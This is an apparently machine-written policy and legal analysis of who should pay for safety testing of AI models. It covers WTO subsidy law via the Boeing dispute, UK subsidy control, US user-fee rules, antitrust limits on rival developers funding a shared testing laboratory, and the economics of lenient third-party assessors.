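The Boeing dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a closer precedent for a free testing facility than pollution monitoring or carcass disposal. For fifteen years the EU and the US argued over American support for the aircraft maker, which included free use of laboratories, equipment and staff at NASA and the Department of Defense. The UK has its own subsidy law, which covers services as well as goods. The US has no general law against subsidies, but it has rules on when federal agencies should charge for their work.

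### The WTO's definition of a subsidy

Under the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, support for a company has to meet three conditions before another country can challenge it as a subsidy:

- Financial contribution: a government transfers money, gives up revenue, buys goods, or provides goods or services other than general infrastructure.
- Benefit: the company gets better terms than it could have got on the market.
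- Specificity: the support goes only to certain companies or industries.

A subsidy that meets all three conditions is not necessarily unlawful. The agreement bans subsidies that depend on exports or on the use of domestic goods. A government that objects to any other kind has to prove that the subsidy harmed its own industry, for example by taking sales from its companies. EU law is stricter, since a member state normally needs approval before it pays a subsidy.

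### What the WTO decided about Boeing

The EU brought the case in June 2005 over support that Boeing received between 1989 and 2006, according to the UK government's *Trade dispute DS353* (2022). Under eight aeronautics research programmes, NASA paid Boeing for research and gave it access to the agency's facilities, equipment and employees. The Department of Defense also paid Boeing and opened its facilities to it under 23 programmes. Boeing could use the resulting technology in its airliners and usually kept the patents.

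The US argued that its agencies had bought research. This mattered because the agreement mentions government purchases of goods but not of services. The first WTO panel accepted that purchases of services fall outside the agreement, so it asked whether each arrangement was mainly for the government's use or for Boeing's. It decided that much of the research was mainly for Boeing's use and was therefore not a purchase of services.

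The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, replaced this reasoning in 2012. It treated the arrangements as joint ventures in which both sides pooled resources and shared the results. It compared the government's share to an investor's stake in a company, and so found that the government had made a financial contribution. It did not decide whether purchases of services are exempt.

The Appellate Body looked at private research contracts to decide whether Boeing had benefited. The EU had argued that a private client normally owns the inventions it pays for, whereas US law leaves them with the contractor and gives the government a free licence. The Appellate Body concluded that Boeing had received better terms than the market would have given it, but its review of the private contracts is confidential and left out of the published report. Specificity was easy to establish because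 the programmes covered only aviation technology. The patent policy alone was not specific, since it applied to government contractors in general.

According to Hillman and Reynolds's (2020) summary of the 2012 outcome, the subsidies that caused harm were the NASA and Defense Department research arrangements and certain tax breaks. The research support helped Boeing develop the technology for its 787 and launch the aircraft earlier, which reduced Airbus's sales and held down its prices.

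Estimates of Boeing's subsidies differed. A release on the trade website Airframer quotes the first panel's estimate of at least $5.3 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *WTO panel says Boeing received banned U.S. subsidies* (2011) reported that $2.2 billion of Boeing's total came from export tax breaks that the US had already ended. In a statement published by Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2011), Boeing put the remainder at no more than $2.7 billion, of which $2.6 billion was NASA research funding. The EU's original claim was far larger, and a submission by USTR, the US government's trade office, disputes the EU's assumption that NASA had "transferred" $10.4 billion.

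The US then changed the terms of Boeing's patent licences and declared that it had complied. A new panel disagreed in 2017. According to *United States* (2019), the WTO Appellate Body's report on the later appeal, the panel ruled that the new licences had not withdrawn the subsidy and that NASA and the Defense Department had kept subsidising Boeing's research after 2006. But the EU failed to prove that the research support was still harming sales of Airbus's newer A350. The panel found continuing harm only from a cut in a Washington State business tax, worth $325 million to the aerospace industry from 2013 to 2015. In a press release quoted by Third World Network, USTR said that the 2019 appeal left this tax measure as the only one still in breach. In October 2020 the WTO authorised the EU to retaliate with measures worth up to about $4 billion a year.

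### How a testing institute compares

| | Boeing's research with NASA and the Defense Department | Free tests by a state AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of government staff and equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Government payments to the company | Yes | Not for the tests |
| What the company gets | Technology for a new aircraft, and patents | Reports of faults, and evidence of safety |
| What the company provides | Staff, facilities and money | Access to unreleased models, free use of them, and staff time |
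| What the company sells | Aircraft, which are goods | Mostly online services |
| Proven harm to a rival | Lost sales at Airbus | None so far |

A free test would probably count as a financial contribution, because the government is providing a service. It would be specific if only AI developers could get one. It is harder to say whether the test confers a benefit, since the developer gives something in return.

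The Appellate Body's method offers little help with this. In *United States*, a commentary on the Boeing ruling, Neven and Sykes (2014) argue that patent rights were only one term of the deal, and that a private client might also have given Boeing the patents in exchange for paying less. Neven and Sykes would compare either everything Boeing received with everything it contributed, or what the government spent with the value of what it got.

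The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about an AI test. In an invented example, an institute spends £1 million testing a model. The developer spends £0.3 million supplying access and engineers, and receives a report it would have paid £0.8 million for. It gains £0.5 million, so it has received a subsidy by the first measure. If what the government learned about the model's dangers is worth £3 million to the public, the government has made a good bargain by the second measure. WTO law ordinarily uses the first measure, the benefit to the company.

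Neven and Sykes also doubt that a private benchmark always exists. No private client would pay for research whose only product is national defence, and NASA may be a better partner in space research than any company. An institute that uses classified knowledge of weapons in its tests could make the same argument.

Neven and Sykes add that if a government would have developed a technology anyway, charging for its use is inefficient, because letting another firm use it costs nothing. They say that Boeing's competitors should then have had the technology free as well. By this reasoning, an institute that would have tested a model for its own purposes should give the developer the results free. Sharing with competitors too makes sense for a new testing method, but a list of weaknesses in one company's model is useful mainly to that company and to anyone who wants to attack it.

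Harm would be harder still to prove. A developer might claim that free testing let a rival release its model earlier, as Airbus did about Boeing's 787. Neven and Sykes object that the WTO assumed Airbus would have launched the same aircraft at the same time whatever Boeing did. In their hypothetical example, Airbus earns 5 if both companies launch late, 4 if only Airbus launches early, and 3.5 if both launch early. If a subsidy leads Boeing to launch early and Airbus does the same, Airbus loses 1.5. The WTO would put the loss at only 0.5, because its method assumes Airbus would have launched early anyway. If both launching early were worth 5.5 to Airbus, the subsidy would help it. AI companies watch one another's releases closely and can bring their own forward, so the objection applies at least as strongly to them.

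### Goods and services

The subsidies agreement covers trade in goods, so although the support can be a service, the harm has to occur in a market for goods. A company that sells access to a chatbot over the internet is generally selling a service, so free testing of the chatbot would be very hard to challenge under the agreement. The agreement could apply if the model goes into a car, a robot or a medical device that competes with imports. The complaining government would then have to show that testing the model, probably a tiny part of the product's cost, had affected sales of the whole product.

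The WTO's separate agreement on services does little more about subsidies than commit members to negotiate. But a member that has promised equal treatment to foreign suppliers in a sector might break that promise by offering free tests only to its own companies. That argument would be weak against the UK, whose institute mostly tests American models.

Only governments can bring WTO cases, and none appears to have brought one over AI testing. A government that did would struggle to get a final ruling. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a country such as the US can block an adverse ruling by appealing it. An importing country can impose extra duties on subsidised goods on its own, but it cannot do this to services delivered over the internet.

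### The UK's Subsidy Control Act

British subsidy law has no gap for services. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 defines a subsidy as financial assistance from public resources that gives some enterprises an economic advantage over others and could affect competition, trade or investment. This is close to the EU definition of state aid. The Act counts providing services as financial assistance. The enterprise can be foreign, so OpenAI and Anthropic qualify just as a British company would.

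The AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models meet most of this definition. Taxpayers fund them, only some developers get them, and those developers compete for British customers. It is doubtful that the tests give developers an advantage, because that requires terms better than a company could reasonably expect on the market. A developer could argue that it provides access to its models in return. It could also point out that METR does not charge developers either, but METR is a non-profit funded by donations, so its terms are poor evidence of a market price.

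If a test is a subsidy, the institute may still provide it. The Act exempts assistance of up to £315,000 to one enterprise over about three financial years, provided that the authority follows the procedure for it. In the example above, the developer's gain of £0.5 million from a single test would exceed the allowance. The institute would then have to assess the subsidy against seven principles. Among other things, it should:

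- pursue a public purpose, such as correcting a market failure;
- change what the beneficiary does;
- normally avoid paying for what the beneficiary would have funded anyway;
- do more good than harm, including to competition and trade.

A test that draws on secret intelligence fits these principles well, because no developer could have bought it. Developers already run many standard benchmarks themselves, so those fit the principles poorly.

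Subsidies given to safeguard national security are also exempt. The government renamed the institute in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons would fit the exemption well, but a test of whether a chatbot gives biased answers would not.

The Secretary of State, or anyone whose interests a subsidy may affect, can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision to grant it. Those affected would include a British developer who could not get a test, or a private evaluator who lost work to the institute. The tribunal can order recovery of the money. Challengers usually have one month to apply, which normally runs from publication in the government's subsidy database. An institute that does not regard its tests as subsidies will publish nothing there, so a company might not find out what a competitor received.

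No reported case concerns AI testing. The tribunal's first case under the Act, in 2023, involved a shared facility. A private waste company unsuccessfully argued that Durham County Council was subsidising its commercial waste collections by using the same staff and vehicles for both commercial and household waste.

### The Treasury's rule on charges

Even where the Act allows free testing, British public bodies have separate guidance on charging. Under *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook on public spending, a charge for a public service should normally recover its full cost. Full cost includes overheads, wear on buildings and equipment, and the cost of capital, so it is well above the incremental cost of one more test. Ministers can charge less, but the Treasury expects them to justify the subsidy and plan for full recovery unless they intend the subsidy to last.

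Whether the rule applies to the institute depends on whom it is serving, as with public tasks in EU law. The institute has no service to charge for when it tests models to inform ministers, but retesting a developer's fixes and writing a detailed engineering report look like services.

Full cost recovery might end the tests. In the invented example, the developer would spend £0.3 million on access and then pay £1 million for a report worth £0.8 million to it. Testing is voluntary, so it would decline, and the public would lose information worth £3 million. The institute could instead charge for repairs and retests, where the developer's benefit is clearest, and leave the government to pay for what it wants to know. It could set these charges by contract, but it would need legislation to impose a compulsory fee.

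That would also be a fair answer to British taxpayers who ask why they are paying for work on American products. British people use those products, and criminals and hostile states can use them against Britain. This is a good reason to pay for finding the dangers, but a much weaker one to pay for improving the products.

### American user charges

The US places few limits on states competing for companies with tax breaks and grants. Neven and Sykes cite Sykes's earlier argument that this may work better than the WTO's or the EU's rules, partly because nobody can work out the net effect of all of a government's taxes and regulations on a company. A company that objects to a rival's free federal testing therefore cannot bring the equivalent of a state-aid complaint and has to rely on the rules about fees.

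The main statute dates from 1952 and is now section 9701 of title 31 of the US Code. It states Congress's view that a service an agency provides to a person should be "self-sustaining to the extent possible". Agency heads "may" set charges, which must be fair and take account of the government's costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest.

In 1974 the Supreme Court limited these charges in two cases, one about fees on cable television companies and the other about fees on power companies. An agency can charge a company for a specific service, but it cannot use the 1952 statute to spread the cost of regulation over an industry, because that would be a tax, and only Congress can impose taxes. Under this law, a federal AI testing centre could therefore charge a developer for a test, but it could not charge every developer a levy to fund its core staff or monitoring.

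### Whether a free test is a special benefit

Circular A-25, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the statute. They should charge an identifiable recipient who gets a "special benefit" beyond what the general public receives. In the 1993 version, a service provides one if it does any of the following:

- It brings the recipient more immediate or substantial gains than the public gets, as a patent does.
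- It gives a business stability or increases public confidence in it, as deposit insurance does for banks.
- The agency performs it at the recipient's request, and it goes beyond what others in the same industry regularly receive.

A test that a developer requests before releasing a model appears to satisfy all three. The developer learns about faults in time to repair them, a good result reassures customers, and many competitors get no such test. By contrast, the federal centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 on its own initiative, so charging DeepSeek for it would make no sense.

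The best argument against a fee is that the public is the main beneficiary. Under the circular, an agency should not charge when the beneficiary is hard to identify and the service mainly helps the public. That exception does not quite fit a test of one company's model, because the company is an identifiable beneficiary. But an agency can recover its full cost, without deducting a share for the public, only if the public's benefit is incidental to the recipient's. In AI testing it may not be incidental, since the government has its own reasons for wanting to know whether a model can help attackers.

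The centre could therefore charge for part of a test. If $700,000 of a $1 million test goes to work on threats to national security and $300,000 to work on the developer's repairs, the centre could charge $300,000. OMB can also approve exceptions to the charging rule, and agencies must review those exceptions at least every four years.

Free testing could also be provided under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory give a company staff, services, facilities and equipment "with or without reimbursement", but not money. A developer and the testing centre could use one if they are really doing joint research. Joint research can therefore justify free testing under American law, although the WTO treated it as a reason to look for a subsidy in the Boeing case.

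### NIST's calibration fees

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the federal AI testing centre began, already charges companies for calibration. Manufacturers and laboratories send it instruments such as thermometers and weights, and NIST checks them against its own standards. The fee is based on the cost of the work and can run to thousands of dollars for a demanding calibration. Congress pays for most of the research behind the standards.

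A separate statute requires NIST to charge for such services unless waiving the fee would best serve the government's interest. It also lets NIST use the fee to reimburse the budget that covered the cost. Under the general rule in Circular A-25, fees go to the Treasury unless a law provides otherwise, so an agency that adds a fee may take on more administrative work without keeping any of the revenue.

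A testing centre could divide its costs the same way, with taxpayers funding its test methods and developers paying for the tests they request. But NIST's model depends on a steady market. Thousands of customers need calibrations, many of which they can get from private laboratories, and NIST has no stake in whether a thermometer passes. A centre that tests models for only a few companies could come to depend on their fees, as some drug regulators may have done.

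Nobody appears to have sued to make a federal agency charge for AI testing, and such a suit would probably fail. The word "may" in the 1952 statute leaves the decision to agency heads, and a rival developer would first have to show that the free test had injured it. Companies that sue over user charges have usually received a bill. Congress, its auditors and OMB could question free testing, and a foreign government could complain to the WTO if the tested model went into goods.

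## Competition law when rival developers fund a facility together

When rival developers fund a testing facility themselves, subsidy law is largely irrelevant because no government is giving anyone an advantage. Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) applies instead, because companies that are supposed to compete are cooperating. Neither the EU nor the US forbids rivals to share a tester. Legal problems usually arise from what the rivals learn about each other, or agree with each other, while running the facility.

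### Article 101 and the 2023 guidelines

Suppose four leading developers set up a joint laboratory to test their models before release. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between undertakings that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, restrict competition by object, so the European Commission does not have to prove their effects on competition. For other agreements, it has to compare the market with what it would have been without the agreement.

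A restrictive agreement is still lawful under Article 101(3) if the companies can show four things:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether a joint facility complies with EU competition law, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they get it wrong. A shared laboratory that only tested models would probably not restrict competition, since each developer could still decide what to sell and when.

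The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors deal separately with joint research, joint purchasing, standards and exchanges of information, and the laboratory might do all four. A companion regulation exempts joint research and development, including technical testing, if competitors' combined market share is no more than 25% and every participant has full access to the final results. The access condition suits joint work on a new test for deception much better than a confidential report on one company's model.

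### US antitrust law and the cooperative research act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". An article on the legal site Lawfare explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

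The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, testing and production. Courts must apply the rule of reason to ventures it covers. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, they owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. The chip makers' consortium SEMATECH filed such a notice in 1988.

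A laboratory that develops and runs AI tests should qualify for the Act's protection, but the Act excludes exchanges about prices, sales or marketing unless the venture reasonably needs them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, therefore describes the Act as only partial protection for developers that want to slow down together.

American companies also lack general guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included a safety zone for ventures with up to 20% of the market. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a blog post by the commentator aicentral, reports that the agencies began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and that the International Center for Law & Economics proposed a 25% threshold for research. The agencies were still working on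 the replacement in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should cover.

Ventures above these thresholds are not automatically unlawful, but their participants have to justify them in full. The four leading developers would probably hold more than 25% of any market for advanced models, so the thresholds mostly help small developers that want to pool their testing.

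### Confidential information passing through the assessor

A shared assessor learns what each developer would most like to hide from the others, including what its next model can do and roughly when it will be ready. Suppose the assessor tests developer A's unreleased model in March and finds that it can complete a week-long software project alone. If a tester then suggests trying the same project on developer B's model in April, B learns something about A's next product and can change its own plans.

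The 2023 guidelines list future product characteristics among the information that competitors may not safely share, whether directly or through a third party. The third party can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels of plastic-additive makers, although it made no additives itself.

American courts have recently faced a similar problem with pricing software. Two federal appeals courts decided such cases within eleven months, and both asked whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because pricing software recommends a price to each client, while an assessor produces a test report. Still, an assessor might train an automated attack tool on the weaknesses of A's unreleased model and then use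 it on B's, which would be pooling even if it made B's model safer.

The usual safeguard is an information barrier. The laboratory gives each developer a separate team and separate storage, and no developer sees another's schedule or results. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

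Publishing only averages may not stop rivals from learning each other's results. If the laboratory tests two models and announces an average score of 70, a developer that scored 60 can work out that its rival scored 80. Until 2023, the American agencies' guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of it, so a group of four developers would not have qualified. Three-month-old scores might describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

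Warnings about attacks are much safer to share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The laboratory could therefore tell all four developers that a certain kind of prompt gets past safeguards, as long as it did not reveal how well each unreleased model performs.

### Coordinated release dates

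Suppose the laboratory's secure room holds one model at a time, so the four members take turns from May to August. Somebody proposes that no member release its model until all four have been tested, so that nobody loses by going last. If A is tested in May, its customers would then wait three extra months for the other members' tests to finish. This is close to an agreement to limit output, which American courts may condemn *per se*.

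A safety motive may not protect companies that agree to a delay. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. EU law is more open to safety arguments, because safety can count as a benefit to consumers under Article 101(3), but the companies would still have to show that the delay was indispensable.

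The car industry shows why regulators worry about rivals who cooperate on safety technology. In 1969 the US government sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the claim. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over diesel exhaust cleaning. The two companies had met legitimately with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the cartel, to discuss the technology. But the three had also agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required.

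AI developers could do the same by agreeing that a certain pass mark is good enough and that none of them will spend money to exceed it. Competition law would protect safety by prohibiting such an agreement.

To avoid both problems, the founding agreement should leave each member free to choose its own release date and to exceed any common standard. The laboratory should send each company its results as soon as they are ready. If a waiting period is necessary, a government can impose one by law. Companies are generally not liable under competition law for conduct that the law compels, and in the US rivals may lobby together for such a law.

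### Fees and standards that raise rivals' costs

A large company can profit from a rule that increases its own costs if the rule increases a rival's costs by more. Suppose a rule, which a large developer may have proposed, requires every developer to buy tests costing £5 million a year. The tests cost 50p a subscriber for a developer with ten million subscribers and £50 a subscriber for one with 100,000. If the small developer leaves the market and the large one can then charge £2 more a year, the large one gains £1.50 a subscriber.

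Standards can have this effect without a fee. A company that runs its model on its own servers could manage a requirement to monitor everything users do with it, but a developer that publishes its model's weights could not, because its customers run the model on their own machines. The requirement might still be justified, since a model that nobody can monitor may be more dangerous. Competition authorities are badly placed to judge whether it is, so they tend to look at how the standard was made.

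How a standard is set can matter under antitrust law, as it did in *Allied Tube* (1988). A fire-safety association was considering whether its code should allow plastic as well as steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel interests recruited 230 new members to vote the proposal down, and the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust law. Under the 2023 EU guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

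The facility can avoid the problem by charging firms more as their size or use increases and exempting the smallest. An equal fee would overcharge small firms, as the example of S, M and L showed. Exemption from fees should depend on a firm's revenue, but exemption from tests should depend on what its model can do, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

A developer with a seat on the facility's board could use it to harm a rival. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an employee of a boiler-equipment maker used a seat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to help issue a letter that made a competitor's product look unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing. A board without a developer majority reduces this risk, but members who seem independent may represent investors in a developer. Aicentral notes that Microsoft owns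 roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. A developer and its large investors should probably share one vote.

### Refusing access to outsiders

The laboratory might start as a convenience for its four members, but if large customers and insurers begin to ask for its reports, a developer that cannot get one will struggle to sell its model, however safe the model is.

*Radiant Burners* (1961) involved almost exactly this complaint. A gas burner manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had refused its product a seal of approval after tests that were not objective, partly because competitors influenced them, and that gas suppliers in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court held that the company had a valid claim if it could prove the facts. In 1985 the Court limited automatic condemnation of this kind of exclusion to certain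 cases, such as those where the group controls something essential for competing. The laboratory would be more likely to meet that condition as more buyers relied on its reports.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding weaknesses in important computer systems, gives some idea of how valuable membership can be. According to aicentral, its members had exclusive access to the model Mythos Preview, and an article on ProMarket argued that the arrangement could breach the Sherman Act. But Glasswing is a security project built around one company's model, so it is only partly comparable to a facility that rival developers fund together.

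The joint laboratory could reduce the risk by opening membership to any developer that meets published criteria and by selling tests to non-members on the same terms. It can refuse a company on security grounds if members must meet the same requirements. An independent appeal would help, because a rejected company will often compete with the companies that wrote the criteria.

### Commercial evaluators that lose their customers

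A shared facility can harm evaluators as well as developers. A private firm with fixed costs of £3 million a year would just break even if it sold one evaluation a year to each of twelve customers for £300,000 and each evaluation cost £50,000 to run. If a free public facility took four of those customers, the firm would have to charge the other eight £425,000 each to break even, which would give them a reason to leave too.

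Nobody appears to have documented such a case in AI evaluation, and skilled evaluators may currently be so scarce that a good one would not run out of work. Firms that run routine benchmarks are more vulnerable than those that run specialist biological tests, because any competent firm can run the benchmarks. The loss would matter beyond the firm itself. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, commercial and non-profit, partly so that the world does not depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed.

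Competition law offers the firm limited help because a public body carrying out a public task is not an undertaking. In the EU, the firm's better option is the state-aid complaint described earlier. A government can avoid the harm by limiting its free tests to those that need secret information or legal powers, and paying private evaluators for the rest through open tenders. It could also give small developers vouchers to spend with any qualified evaluator.

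A shared facility could also harm evaluators if the four leading developers use it to buy all their testing together, because they may be able to force down what evaluators earn. Under the 2023 guidelines, such market power is unlikely if the buyers together have no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The four developers would probably exceed 15% in both. The facility would face less legal risk if its members could also hire evaluators separately.

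### The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver

Developers and lawyers had discussed these risks for some time. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint safety testing and resource pooling even when they were clearly beneficial. The dispute became public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. He wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

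OpenAI disagreed that an antitrust waiver was needed. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need one to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In the same report, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry".

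Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance on cyber threats to cover AI, and offered a meeting to any developer that wanted one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that nobody had yet asked for one. According to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), companies had approached Congress and federal regulators by 7 October to request a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request goes well beyond Amodei's safety conversations.

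In testimony reported in FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability and said they were asking for such an exemption. It would protect a developer from claims by people its products harm. Congress could grant it separately from an antitrust waiver, which would protect the developer from claims that it had colluded with competitors, and could also grant the waiver alone. Amodei's request concerned collusion, although OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability.

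Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Judging by that list, the exemption would cover sharing a warning about a dangerous fault, but not agreeing on fees or release dates. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is uncertain whether the exemption will become law.

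Most antitrust specialists who have spoken publicly think that joint testing needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, finds that American enforcers seem to agree that existing law can accommodate it, but treats a joint slowdown as much riskier. Felstead (2026) also argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to remove the fear of liability.

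In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported a panel of experts' views on coordinated slowdowns. Most rejected a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its respondents, but their answers hardly favoured the largest AI companies.

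Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging an agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements and treat the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. Developers that want to fund a laboratory together would therefore be wise to notify it under the cooperative research act, which costs little and caps the damages, and to keep any discussion of slowing down out of its meetings.

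The European Commission does not appear to have taken a public position on the waiver. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, because Article 101 covers agreements made elsewhere if companies put them into effect in the EU.

### Whether a Frontier Model Forum fund would entrench its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the Forum convene a pooled fund for outside assessments. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", and his objection would also apply to such a fund. Cohere competes with those companies, but he could still be right.

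Companies that pay into a shared fund would gain a competitive advantage only if the payment also gave them influence over something their rivals need. They might write the first list of approved assessors and tests to suit their own kind of model. Regulators short of expertise could then adopt the list, and insurers and customers could follow. A newcomer would have to satisfy rules drafted by the companies it was trying to overtake. This sequence is plausible, and the developers may already be working on a related project. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the three companies are planning an industry standards body.

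Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent non-profit should run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and that this would help with antitrust concerns. The Forum did something similar when the Meridian Institute initially managed its AI Safety Fund. This structure makes it harder for a member to choose a lenient assessor or see a competitor's results. But if contributions are voluntary, members can still threaten to stop paying, and whoever writes the administrator's charter can settle many questions in advance.

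A better reply is that small developers could end up better off. If the largest companies pay most of the cost and the fund publishes its methods, a newcomer gets tests it could not afford to develop. Without a fund, each developer has to hire its own assessor, which is easiest for companies that already have money and contacts. Ferguson's own description of the market in August 2026 is also somewhat reassuring. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) quotes him calling competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and reports his view that the cost of building a competitive model is falling.

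The entrenchment argument is therefore weak against a fund that only pays for research and voluntary tests, but strong if developers need the fund's approval to sell a model, because the members would then partly control their rivals' access to the market. In that case, a public body should appoint the administrator and set the criteria for assessors, and a company such as Cohere should be able to get a test on the same terms as members without joining the Forum.

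## Experiments and natural experiments on who pays the assessor

The case for a pooled fund rests on the prediction that assessors will be lenient with companies that can drop them. Economists have tested this in a field experiment on pollution audits in India and in a study of a credit-rating agency that began charging the companies it rated. Neither study involved AI, but both measured how much the assessors' reports changed.

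### A simple model of leniency

Suppose an AI model has failed a test, and the assessor has to decide whether to say so plainly or soften the report. Let V be the profit the assessor expects from this client in later years, a the chance that the client rehires it after a lenient report, and b the chance after an honest one. Somebody exposes a lenient report with probability p, and the assessor then loses L, which might include its licence and its other clients. Leniency pays if:

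(a − b)V > pL

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client is worth £500,000 in future profit and an honest report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 40%. Honesty then costs the assessor £250,000 in expected profit. If a dishonest report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the assessor must stand to lose more than £5 million from exposure for honesty to be more profitable. At a 25% chance, the threshold falls to £1 million.

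The formula has no term for who pays the assessor. The payer matters only if it can use the money to make a larger than b. When a regulator picks the assessor and fixes the fee, a equals b, so leniency brings in no extra business even if the company pays the bill. A pooled fund would not solve the problem if each company could choose its own assessor. The fee also has to be fixed in advance because an assessor that the company cannot replace could otherwise demand money to withhold a bad report.

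Companies can also get flattering results from honest assessors by consulting several in private and publishing only the best result. If each assessor would independently pass a borderline model with a probability of 30%, a company that consults three has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of at least one pass, and a company that consults five has an 83% chance. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit-rating agencies to agree to charge up front, which at least meant that an agency no longer had to deliver a welcome rating to be paid.

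### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit. A private auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. At the time of the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Few people trusted the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements and inventing readings, which let them charge less than auditors who did the work. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the experiment's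 funders, many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The main account of the experiment is by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. With the Board's cooperation, they changed the rules for a random half of the eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The sample contained 473 plants, of which 233 came under the new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and 240 stayed under the old ones. There were four changes:

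- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
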